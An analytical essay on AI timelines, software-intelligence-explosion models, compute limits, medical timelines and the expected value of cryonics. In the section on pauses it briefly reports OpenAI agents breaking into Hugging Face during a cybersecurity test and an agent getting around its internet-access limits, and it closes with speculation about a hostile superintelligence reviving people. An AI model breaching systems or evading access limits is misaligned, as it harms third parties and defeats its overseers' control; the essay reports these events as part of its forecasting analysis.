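Computing power could run short before AI reaches human level, even if the methods are sound. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, drew about 946 megawatts in September 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Without more efficient chips, a hundred times as much computing would need about 95 gigawatts, around a fifth of the electricity the United States uses. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could stop the growth of computing power almost at once.

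AI labour is also expensive to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62 per cent in a month, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 and nearly $6 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but an AI that could do a researcher's job wouldn't immediately be cheap enough to run in millions of copies.

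*METR time horizons now 10x year* expects the fast trend to slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up more of companies' computing power. Companies started with a small amount of reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Once it takes a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. Ord also predicts a slowdown from 2027. METR, however, saw no major obstacle at Anthropic in computing power, data or algorithms for the next 12 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's admission that its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

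How much a slowdown delays the date depends on how far there is to go. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2027 and once a year after that. Starting from METR's 16 hours in March 2026, it reaches a working year in August 2029, 13 months later than without the slowdown. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes at OpenAI, it gets there in 2037, a delay of six years. Limits on power and money therefore can't support a late date on their own, and they matter most if sceptics are also right about how AI performs on real work.

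### Pauses and deliberate slowdowns

AI companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI model host, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company announced that it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

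These pauses lasted only a few weeks, so they hardly affect dates that are already uncertain by years. OpenAI launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), less than two months after it announced the September pause. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

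A coordinated slowdown, which Amodei proposed in September and Altman supported, could have a much larger effect. If it halved the pace of progress from December 2026, the extrapolation's central date would move from July 2028 to early 2030, about the same shift as using METR's slowest trend instead of the four-month one. President Trump said the same month that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", so such an agreement would probably require a change of policy in Washington or a worse accident.

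Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians leave out the possibility that governments or companies will hold AI back, so they aren't predictions of actual arrival dates. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI is feasible by 2030, and a 25 per cent chance that it would be held back beyond then, should put the chance that it arrives by 2030 at about 37 per cent, if the two are independent.

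### Results to look for by late 2027

Another year of data should help to separate the two sides, though some measures will help more than others.

| Measure | Expected by autumn 2027 on an early view | Expected on a late view |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, about 40 hours in September 2026 | 320 hours or more | 145 hours or less |
| Tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time, about 16 minutes in October 2026 | About 2 hours | Under half an hour |
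| AI-designed tests that METR's staff consider useful | Many | Few or none |

The early figures in the first two rows assume a doubling every four months. The late figure for METR's horizon uses its slowest trend, which still reaches a working year before 2030, so even a disappointing result would lend little support to a forecast of human-level AI in the 2060s. The second row is a better test. If agents in ordinary use can be trusted with two-hour tasks by then, the gap between benchmarks and real work is closing at METR's pace and an early date becomes much more likely. If they still fail one twenty-minute task in five, forecasters should stop treating METR's trend as a guide to when AI can replace experts.

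A long pause in AI training would complicate the comparison because it would delay human-level AI without showing that the sceptics had been right about what the technology could do. If companies kept installing chips during the pause, progress might be unusually fast when training resumed.

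## How long human-level AI would take to become a singularity

Forecasters who agree on when AI will match human experts can still disagree by more than a decade about when the singularity will arrive, because their dates allow very different amounts of time for takeoff (the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence).

| Forecast | Human-level AI, or the nearest milestone | Superintelligence or singularity | Gap |
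|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | During 2027 | End of 2027 | A year or less |
| Effective Altruism Forum poll | 2035 | 2038.5 | 3.5 years |
| LessWrong survey of 2023 | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | 2045 | 16 years |

Someone who is 75 when human-level AI arrives would be about 76 at the end of the shortest gap and 91 at the end of the longest. But the gap in *AI 2027* ends when superintelligent machines exist, whereas Kurzweil's ends when technology has transformed human life, so his sixteen years include time for the machines to change the world outside their data centres.

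### A simple model of the feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a toy model to show when a takeoff would speed up and when it would slow down. In the model, a developer with a fixed stock of chips has AI that can do every part of AI research. At first the chips can run one machine researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easiest ideas have gone. If it takes fewer than four, the two researchers finish it in less than the two months the first doubling took, and progress speeds up. If it takes more than four, progress slows down.

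| Doubling of efficiency | Researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Time | Papers needed, growing by half each time | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress keeps slowing down. If it takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings get faster, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop a real system long before that. The threshold is a factor of two, because the number of researchers doubles each time. Machines do all the research in both cases, so full automation isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, although Good assumed it would be.

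Forethought expresses the same condition as a return, r, which is the number of times the software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles once. Each doubling of the software then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if r is above 1. In the table r is about 0.6 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the accelerating one. The AI Futures Project's ratio b is much the same quantity as this expression, so its change from 0.7 to 1.2 amounts to lowering r from about 2.1 to 0.8.

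In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call it "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Two of them explained in a note for METR (2026) that they don't use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any help that AI gives to AI research, while others use it for AI that improves itself without people.

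A loop below the threshold can still improve software quickly for a while. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this many extra researchers might cut software's doubling time from six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take four and a half years. If r is 1.4, ten doublings take less than five months. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence, but if ten were enough, even the slowing loop would take less time than the ten-year gap between the LessWrong medians.

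### Published estimates of the return

Before machines do the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought collected Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The last column shows the formula's results, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Time until the formula gives infinity |
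|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 2.6 months |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 4.4 months |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 5.6 months |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 16 months |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Never |

Forethought considers computer vision the closest of these to the most advanced AI. Its estimate for computer vision ranges from 0.8, at which the loop fizzles out, to 2.4, at which it reaches infinity in three months. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested a value at least as high for language models.

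These estimates could easily be too high. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, but those researchers also had more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from the added computing power, the method overstates the researchers' contribution, and r would fall once the supply of chips stopped growing. The computer-vision figure also measures the computing power needed to train a system, while the toy model depends on the computing power needed to run one.

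### Whether experiments need more chips

Machine researchers would still need computing power for experiments, and a million of them sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting. How far this would limit the speed-up depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well one input can replace another. With σ above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. With σ below 1 they can't, and progress has a maximum speed. If research depends equally on labour and computing power, that maximum is

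2^(σ/(1 − σ))

times the present speed, however many researchers the company adds.

Epoch AI, which has argued that computing power could stop a software explosion early, pointed to American manufacturing, where one estimate of σ between labour and capital is 0.7. In AI research that would limit the speed-up to about fivefold. Tom Davidson answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He noted that economists' estimates for the wider economy imply ceilings anywhere from twofold to a hundredfold, and gave several reasons to expect a high one in AI:

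- Most estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold.
- They count additional workers of the same ability, but machine researchers would also become cleverer and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that raising everyone at a company from the level of its median researcher to that of its best would make progress six times as fast.
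- More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

A sceptic can reply to the last point that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those. Davidson answers that such experiments have been getting scarcer for ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but some of that improvement may have depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help mainly in ever larger models, AIs doing research with a fixed stock of chips would soon find few that helped.

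Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies used more of it per employee, by an amount that implied a σ of 2.58. At that value, labour could easily replace computing. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments, which had become more expensive as models grew, σ came out at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing.

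Both results depend on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one-third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year. A constant error wouldn't affect σ, but nobody can tell whether the ratio was constant, because estimates for one company in one year differ 27-fold. Whitfill and Wu showed that if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have started one.

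Other limits would apply even with plenty of chips. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and Epoch AI has argued that this could delay a singularity. If the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of effort, a millionfold increase in effort makes discovery a thousand times faster. Training a new model can take months, which limits the number of generations in a year unless better algorithms also shorten training. AI might also speed up only some of the research. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts", which from outside could look like the start of an explosion.

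Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite limited computing power at 10 to 40 per cent. He defined an explosion as a gain equivalent to using 100,000 times as much computing power for training, achieved within a year and without new hardware. His range is higher than a direct reading of the manufacturing estimates suggests, but even its top end makes a slower takeoff more likely than an explosion.

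### What AI has done for AI research so far

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed since 2021. Staff first wrote everything themselves, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 gave whole files to coding agents. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

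Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so an error in their judgement could affect the whole series. AI also presumably takes over the easiest parts of the work first, so its share of the work can differ from its share of the progress. Anthropic measured its overall pace and found no sustained doubling. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, which hardly contradicts that finding because the margin of error extends well above and below two. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day had grown about eightfold since 2024. If eight times as much code goes with only about twice the progress, writing code was probably not what limited the research.

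Choosing what to try may be a tighter limit, and the gains there are smaller. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can reach only the low branches. It clears them quickly and then stops being useful until someone builds a taller robot. The small gains that AI made in METR's model-training trial fit this picture, but the trial was a hard test. The Decoder reports that contestants have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR gave its models the code from step 78, after most of the easy improvements had been made.

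Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measured ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

1. One more point takes roughly 15 per cent more effective computing, which counts both chips and better algorithms.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so a given percentage increase in effort buys about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
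3. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point makes researchers at least 15 per cent more productive.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic offered in February 2025, when AI gave little measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, that is 9 per cent a point.

On these figures, the loop is too weak to sustain itself. The true value is probably lower, because engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A twofold speed-up would mean only about 4 per cent per point.

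The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already have passed it. An average over 16 points also doesn't show what happened recently. If Anthropic's models gained eight points, roughly the industry's usual rate, in the seven months when its staff's reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4, each point was worth about 15 per cent, which is the threshold. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, so this proves little, but it shows how easily the conclusion could change. In a note for METR, two members of the group called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

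Faster progress alone wouldn't show that the loop had passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a reproduction number for the loop, with a threshold of 1 like the one in Yudkowsky's version of Good's argument. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1 if companies keep adding money and chips, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

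OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures measure what goes into research. In the calculation above, if research effort grows much faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises unless algorithms also improve much faster.

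Naam looked at results instead and asked in September, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He interpreted OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks as flat. The October figures support that interpretation for reliability on short tasks, but not for tasks that take several hours.

A paper published in September 2026 by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others gives the fast view unusually broad backing, since Hinton and Bengio are two of the best-known academic pioneers of neural networks and have no AI model to sell. According to Exame's report on it, *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years*, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Such systems would be the machine researchers that the toy model assumes. Whether their work would speed up or die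 out depends on r, which an extrapolation of task length doesn't measure.

### From superintelligence to factories and medicines

A superintelligence that existed only in data centres would change very little for most people at first. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI may also remain much weaker at managing a hospital or running a building site than at programming.

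Factories provide a slower feedback loop. As companies grow richer, they buy more chips and robots, whose output pays for still more. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines could make more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the time for loops outside software at five to 20 years, compared with a few months for algorithms. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of loop in a simulation. Growth became infinite within six years when software research was fully automated and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors was automated. But machines still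 need sites, power and permits, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

People waiting for a cure for ageing face a further delay, because a treatment's effects on the human body take time to appear. A superintelligence could save many years by choosing better drug candidates, since most now fail in human trials. It might also predict side effects from simulations. But a full lifespan study in mice would still take two or three years, and observing a drug's ten-year effects in people would still take ten years.

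How long a trial would take depends on what the treatment does. In rich countries roughly 2 per cent of 70-year-olds die each year, and the rate rises by about 9 per cent with each year of age. Suppose 10,000 70-year-olds volunteer and half receive the treatment. If it made their bodies eight years younger, it would halve their death rate, and the trial would have a good chance of detecting this in about five months. If it only stopped them from ageing further, their death rate would stay at 2 per cent while the others' slowly rose, and the difference would take about four years to detect. Regulators could act sooner if they trusted a blood test for ageing, but someone would first have to show that the test predicts who lives longer. Smaller safety trials, manufacturing and approval would add to both times.

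Companies can develop medicines quickly when governments make it a priority. In 2020 they took about eleven months to get from the genome of the COVID-19 virus to an authorised vaccine. Governments paid for factories before the trial results were in, and infections were common enough for large trials to finish within months. Ageing causes far more deaths than COVID-19 did, but it does its damage slowly, so a trial of an anti-ageing drug would take longer unless the drug reversed existing damage.

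Amodei predicted in an essay of October 2024 that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He runs an AI company, but his estimate at least allows for experiments and trials. If human-level AI arrives in 2030 and medicine needs five to ten years after superintelligence, a one-year takeoff would put the treatments between 2036 and 2041, and a ten-year takeoff between 2045 and 2050. The wait would be shorter if human-level AI made large advances in biology before superintelligence arrived. For people hoping to live long enough for such treatments, it therefore matters little whether the takeoff lasts three months or a year, but a ten-year takeoff could mean they die before the treatments arrive.

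### Measurements that would settle the question

AI companies already hold much of the evidence on how long human-level AI would take to become a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Researchers could use the first two to calculate the return on research effort, which they currently assume is 1 for lack of better data.

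The remaining unknown is how much a better model adds to research. A company could measure this by randomly giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing budget, and comparing what they discover. If the newer model scored one point higher and its teams achieved 15 per cent more, the loop would be close to sustaining itself, based on the present estimate of the threshold. If they achieved only 3 per cent more, any rapid progress would be coming mainly from money and chips, and would end when those ran short.

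A similar experiment could settle the dispute over computing power by giving teams different amounts of labour and computing. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers sped up progress nearly as much as doubling both, a takeoff of months would be much more plausible. If it barely helped, machine researchers would have to wait for new chips, and the takeoff could last as long as factories took to make them.

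## How the expected date changes the value of cryonics

A person needs cryonics only if they die before medicine can save them. The LessWrong post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* quotes Amodei as writing in August 2026 that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years, or between about 2031 and 2036. If he is right, a healthy young person has little reason to pay for cryonics, but someone who is dying now has a better reason than before.

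### The calculation

Cryonics pays off only if several things all happen, so its expected value is a product:

value = P(death before the medicine) × P(good preservation) × P(storage lasts) × P(a safe and willing future) × P(revival works) × V − cost

Here "the medicine" means treatments good enough to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds more than a year of life expectancy each year. V is what the added life is worth to the person.

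A later date makes people more likely to die before the singularity arrives. It also makes their preservation less likely to last until then, because the organisation has to keep the body cold for longer. If storage fails in 1 per cent of cases each year, someone preserved in 2026 is still in storage with probability 0.94 in 2032, 0.83 in 2045 and 0.58 in 2080. The cost also depends on the date, since members pay dues until they die or no longer need cover. A later date could raise or lower the chance of a safe future.

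Most estimates of the chance that cryonics will work are guesses. Jeff Kaufman's *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) lists the ways it could fail and combines their probabilities into one chance of success. Kaufman would accept odds of 1 in 33, but his estimates came to about 1 in 500. *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2020), by the LessWrong writer niplav, collects other people's estimates, which run from 0.04 per cent to more than 85 per cent. On Metaculus, the median estimate of the chance that someone frozen today would wake up was 2 per cent.

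If, for illustration, the chances are 0.6 for good preservation, 0.5 for the future and 0.2 for revival, the combined chance is 6 per cent before any loss in storage. In 2009, Hanson suggested a way to value the added life. Someone who earns $50,000 a year might value a year of life at $100,000. Discounted at 2 per cent a year from the moment of revival, a very long life is then worth $5 million. Hanson halved this to $2.5 million for a person who only half identifies with whoever wakes up.

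The figures below assume that a person pays Alcor, one of the two largest cryonics organisations, $80,000 at death to preserve only the head, plus $525 a year in dues (the 2016 rate). The risk of death comes from a curve that niplav fitted by eye, and it rises by 11 per cent with each year of age. The curve understates young adults' risk of dying in accidents, so the figures include an extra 0.05 per cent a year.

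| Person in 2026 | | Medicine in 2032 | Medicine in 2045 | Medicine in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, aged 30 | Dies before the medicine | 0.5% | 2.6% | 59% |
| | Storage lasts | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| | Cryonics saves them | 0.03% | 0.15% | 3.2% |
| | Value minus cost | −$3,000 | −$8,000 | +$7,000 |
| Healthy, aged 75 | Dies before the medicine | 26% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| | Storage lasts | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
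| | Cryonics saves them | 1.5% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| | Value minus cost | +$14,000 | +$45,000 | +$12,000 |
| Dying now | Dies before the medicine | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Storage lasts | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| | Cryonics saves them | 5.6% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| | Value minus cost | +$61,000 | +$43,000 | +$7,000 |

Moving the date from 2080 to 2032 makes cryonics about a hundred times less likely to save the 30-year-old, and 1.6 times more likely to save the person who is dying. For healthy people, the chance is greatest if the medicine arrives when they would be in their late nineties, which is about 2050 for the 75-year-old and the 2090s for the 30-year-old. By then nearly everyone their age has died, and further delay only adds to the risk in storage.

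The dollar figures depend heavily on V. If the added life were worth $10 million instead of $2.5 million, cryonics would also be a good buy for the 30-year-old at the 2045 date. Changing the date moves the value of cryonics in the same direction whatever V is.

The table probably overstates the value of cryonics for young people when the expected date is early. A 30-year-old who dies before 2032 is more likely to die in an accident than of a slow disease, and accidents are bad for preservation. A reader of niplav's analysis who had worked on fatal car crashes guessed that only about one victim in ten died later in hospital, where a cryonics team might have had time to reach them.

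The table also assumes that revival becomes possible in the same year as the medicine. Repairing a frozen brain is surely harder than slowing the ageing of a living one, so revival could come much later. A gap of thirty years would cut every chance in the table by about a quarter. The loss could be larger, because few people will sign up for cryonics when medicine keeps them alive, and the organisations would have to look after their patients without fees from new members.

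### Why late dates matter most to the young

Nobody knows the date, so a person should average the value of cryonics over the dates they think possible. Suppose the 30-year-old gives 2032 and 2045 a 45 per cent chance each, and 2080 a 10 per cent chance. Cryonics then has about a 0.4 per cent chance of saving them, and four-fifths of that comes from the 2080 case. Their median date is therefore a poor guide to that value. Two people who expect the medicine around 2040 should value cryonics quite differently if only one of them sees a serious chance of a long delay.

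For the young, then, cryonics is mainly insurance against the early forecasts being wrong. They could put off the decision until 2032, when it should be clearer whether AI has sped up medicine. For a 30-year-old, waiting until then carries a 0.5 per cent risk of dying without being signed up and saves about $3,000 in dues.

People who put off signing up risk never doing it. niplav assumed that 5 per cent of people who mean to sign up lose interest each year, so about a quarter would drop out within six years. Someone who trusts themselves to act later can reasonably wait, and in one version of niplav's analysis a 20-year-old with perfect self-discipline did best by signing up at 52. But the advantage over signing up earlier was tiny, and small changes to the assumptions would remove it.

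### niplav's script

niplav's analysis is a computer script that works out the value of signing up at each age. Its main assumptions were:

- Longevity escape velocity arrives in 2080.
- Cryonics organisations preserve 90 per cent of the members who die, at about 65 per cent of ideal quality.
- Revival has a 5 per cent chance of working. niplav got this by halving an average of published estimates, because cryonics enthusiasts had made many of them.
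- A revived person lives 4,260 more years on average, with only accidents, violence and catastrophes left to kill them.
- Each of those years is worth $50,000, with no discount for distance in time.

On these settings, signing up immediately was worth about $848,000 to a 20-year-old and $3 million to a 40-year-old. The large figures come mostly from the added lifespan. At $50,000 a year, 4,260 years are worth $213 million, 85 times Hanson's figure. niplav also tried a critic's settings, with a 1 per cent chance of revival, a 60 per cent chance of preservation and only 50 extra years. With these, a 20-year-old would lose money by signing up at any age. The loss was about $74,000 if they waited until 78, and larger the earlier they signed up.

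The date was an input that niplav had set "somewhat arbitrarily", and it turned out to matter a great deal. In 2025 Randall, in *Martin Randall's Shortform*, suggested that short AI timelines and high AI risk had made cryonics less attractive. niplav reran the script with earlier dates and agreed. With escape velocity in 2030, signing up was a net loss for people of any age. For someone aged 30, the other results were:

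| Escape velocity | When a 30-year-old should sign up | Greatest value |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Never | Negative |
| 2040 | Between 2036 and 2040 | Under $10,000 |
| 2050 | At once, or better still in 13 years | About $45,000 |

The direction agrees with the calculation above, but the result for 2030 depends on how the script counts costs. It charges every member the full $90,000 for preservation (Alcor's $80,000 plus a surcharge for people outside the United States and Canada), even those who reach escape velocity and never need it. On niplav's curve, a 30-year-old in 2025 had a 0.18 per cent chance of dying by 2030. A hand calculation from the published formulas gives a value of about $6,000 for cover over those five years and a cost of about $95,000. If the member pays for preservation only when they die, the expected cost falls to about $3,000, nearly all of it dues, and the loss becomes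 a small gain.

niplav's text does assume that life insurers would set fair prices and allow for the date of escape velocity. The code doesn't carry that assumption through. The same problem affects a separate simulation in the analysis, in which signing up at 20 was worth $18 million on average but minus $100,000 in the median case. niplav thought the median was negative because escape velocity usually arrived first. A person with insurance would cancel it at that point, having spent far less than $100,000.

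The published formulas also don't support the claim about people of any age. An 80-year-old has about a one in three chance of dying within five years, so on niplav's values they still gain almost $1 million after paying the full price. The claim seems to hold only for people younger than their late fifties.

The advice for 2040 has a different flaw. The 30-year-old is advised to wait until the last few years before escape velocity, and even to sign up in 2040, when there is almost nothing left to insure against. This is because the script adds the chance that humanity dies out before the sign-up date to the chance that the member dies and benefits from preservation. By 2036 the added chance of extinction is 2.6 per cent, nearly six times the member's chance of dying between then and 2040. Without that addition, signing up in 2036 would be a clear loss at the full price.

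### Paying for one year at a time

Cryonics cover resembles fire insurance. A homeowner doesn't refuse this year's policy because houses will be fireproof in fifty years. They pay for this year's risk, and cancel when the risk has gone. If q is the chance of dying this year, F the fee for preservation, m the annual dues, and B the expected benefit to someone who dies and has cover, then a year of cover is worth buying when

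q × (B − F) > m, or B > F + m/q

With the fee at $80,000 and the dues at $525, the benefit has to exceed these amounts:

| Age | Chance of dying this year | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.08% | $744,000 |
| 45 | 0.2% | $346,000 |
| 60 | 0.8% | $146,000 |
| 75 | 3.7% | $94,000 |

Dues make cover expensive for the young, because members pay the same amount however likely they are to die. Without dues, the benefit needed to make cover worth buying would be the same at every age.

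An early date makes this year's cover slightly better value, since a person who dies this year would spend less time in storage. On the figures in the first table, if the medicine and revival come in 2032, the benefit is $141,000, so cover for this year alone is worth buying from about age 61. If they come in 2045, the benefit is $124,000 and the age is about 64, and if they come in 2080, the benefit is $87,000 and the age is about 81. An early date is still bad for the young, because it takes away the later years in which they would have been most likely to need the cover and leaves them with the years in which dues are poor value.

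Actual prices come fairly close to this model. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports in *Nectome* (2026) that he pays about $250 a year for life insurance that will pay out $250,000 if he dies before 2042. He bought the policy when he joined Alcor. It will have cost him very little if the medicine arrives early. Otherwise, he will need new cover at an age when insurers charge much more, which he says he is happy to leave to his future self.

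The costs of joining are harder to recover. niplav estimated tens of hours to learn about cryonics and tens more to sign up, but left that time out of the script. At $25 an hour, 40 hours cost $1,000. If the medicine arrives in 2032, cryonics is worth less than that to the 30-year-old, about $800 before costs. The same hours hardly matter when spread over a wait until 2080. Fixed costs like these, not the $90,000, are the best reason for a young person who expects an early singularity not to sign up.

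### P(doom)

The forecasters who expect the earliest dates often give a high P(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Cryonics offers no protection against that, because an AI that killed everyone would presumably also destroy the frozen bodies or leave nobody to look after them. In the calculation, P(doom) reduces the chance of a future that is safe and willing to revive people, which lowers every estimate of success in proportion.

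Suppose the 0.5 in the table combines a P(doom) of one-third with a 75 per cent chance that a surviving society would be willing to revive people. Cryonics would then stop being worth its price for the person dying now, with the medicine due in 2045, if P(doom) rose above about 57 per cent.

Randall had expected more people to reach that conclusion in public. He recalled that Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that parents who could afford to sign up their children for cryonics and didn't were "lousy" parents, and that Yudkowsky said less about cryonics as his P(doom) rose. People who replied to Randall accepted that a high P(doom) makes cryonics less likely to work. But one argued that short timelines help, because one of the main risks is that society won't stay stable long enough to keep the bodies cold, and if AI arrives early, they won't need to be stored as long.

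In a further reply, a commenter objected that short timelines also mean faster change and so less stability, and suggested separating the risk that accumulates with time from the risk that comes with new technology. If the technology is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, an early date helps anyone asking, "I'm going to die tomorrow, should I get frozen?"

The table shows that this help is small. Moving the date from 2045 to 2032 raises the dying person's chance of getting through storage from 0.83 to 0.94. That gain disappears if the earlier date also raises P(doom) from 33 per cent to more than about 41 per cent, perhaps because researchers have less time to make AI safe. People who think short timelines are much more dangerous than long ones should therefore count an early date as bad news even for the dying.

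niplav also ran the script with a 40 per cent risk of extinction before 2035 and found that signing up still didn't pay. That run says little about P(doom), because the published script partly counts extinction as a point in favour of signing up.

Another common defence is that most plans, like cryonics, are useful only if humanity survives. A student who goes to college or a couple saving for a house is also betting that the world will last another ten or twenty years. If everyone dies, giving up cryonics won't have helped. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects cryonics because of P(doom) but still pays into a pension. But it doesn't work against someone who would otherwise spend the money this year, because a holiday taken in 2027 is worth having even if the world ends in 2035.

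The participants in Randall's thread disagreed about this. One thought that short timelines and high risk make cryonics cheaper in real terms, since people with more income than they need lose less by not saving it. Another answered that the money should go on time off and other things that are good now. The first replied that he had already run out of easy ways to buy happiness. For someone in his position, a small chance of revival competes with few other uses of the money, but someone with debts or young children has many.

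The time it takes to sign up for cryonics can be a bigger obstacle than the money. One person in the thread said he had not spent the tens of hours required because he thought catastrophe was likely and he had a lot of work to do.

### Revival by a hostile AI

Some people fear being revived more than staying dead. A superintelligence with bad aims might wake frozen people in order to use or hurt them. niplav describes three ways this could happen, and considers all of them very unlikely:

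- An automated economy outlives human control, and an algorithm keeps revived people alive only to fulfil a contract.
- A superintelligence turns malevolent, through a near miss in its design or because someone built it that way, and makes copies of the people it scans.
- An AI with no interest in human welfare wants information about the past and interrogates those who remember it.

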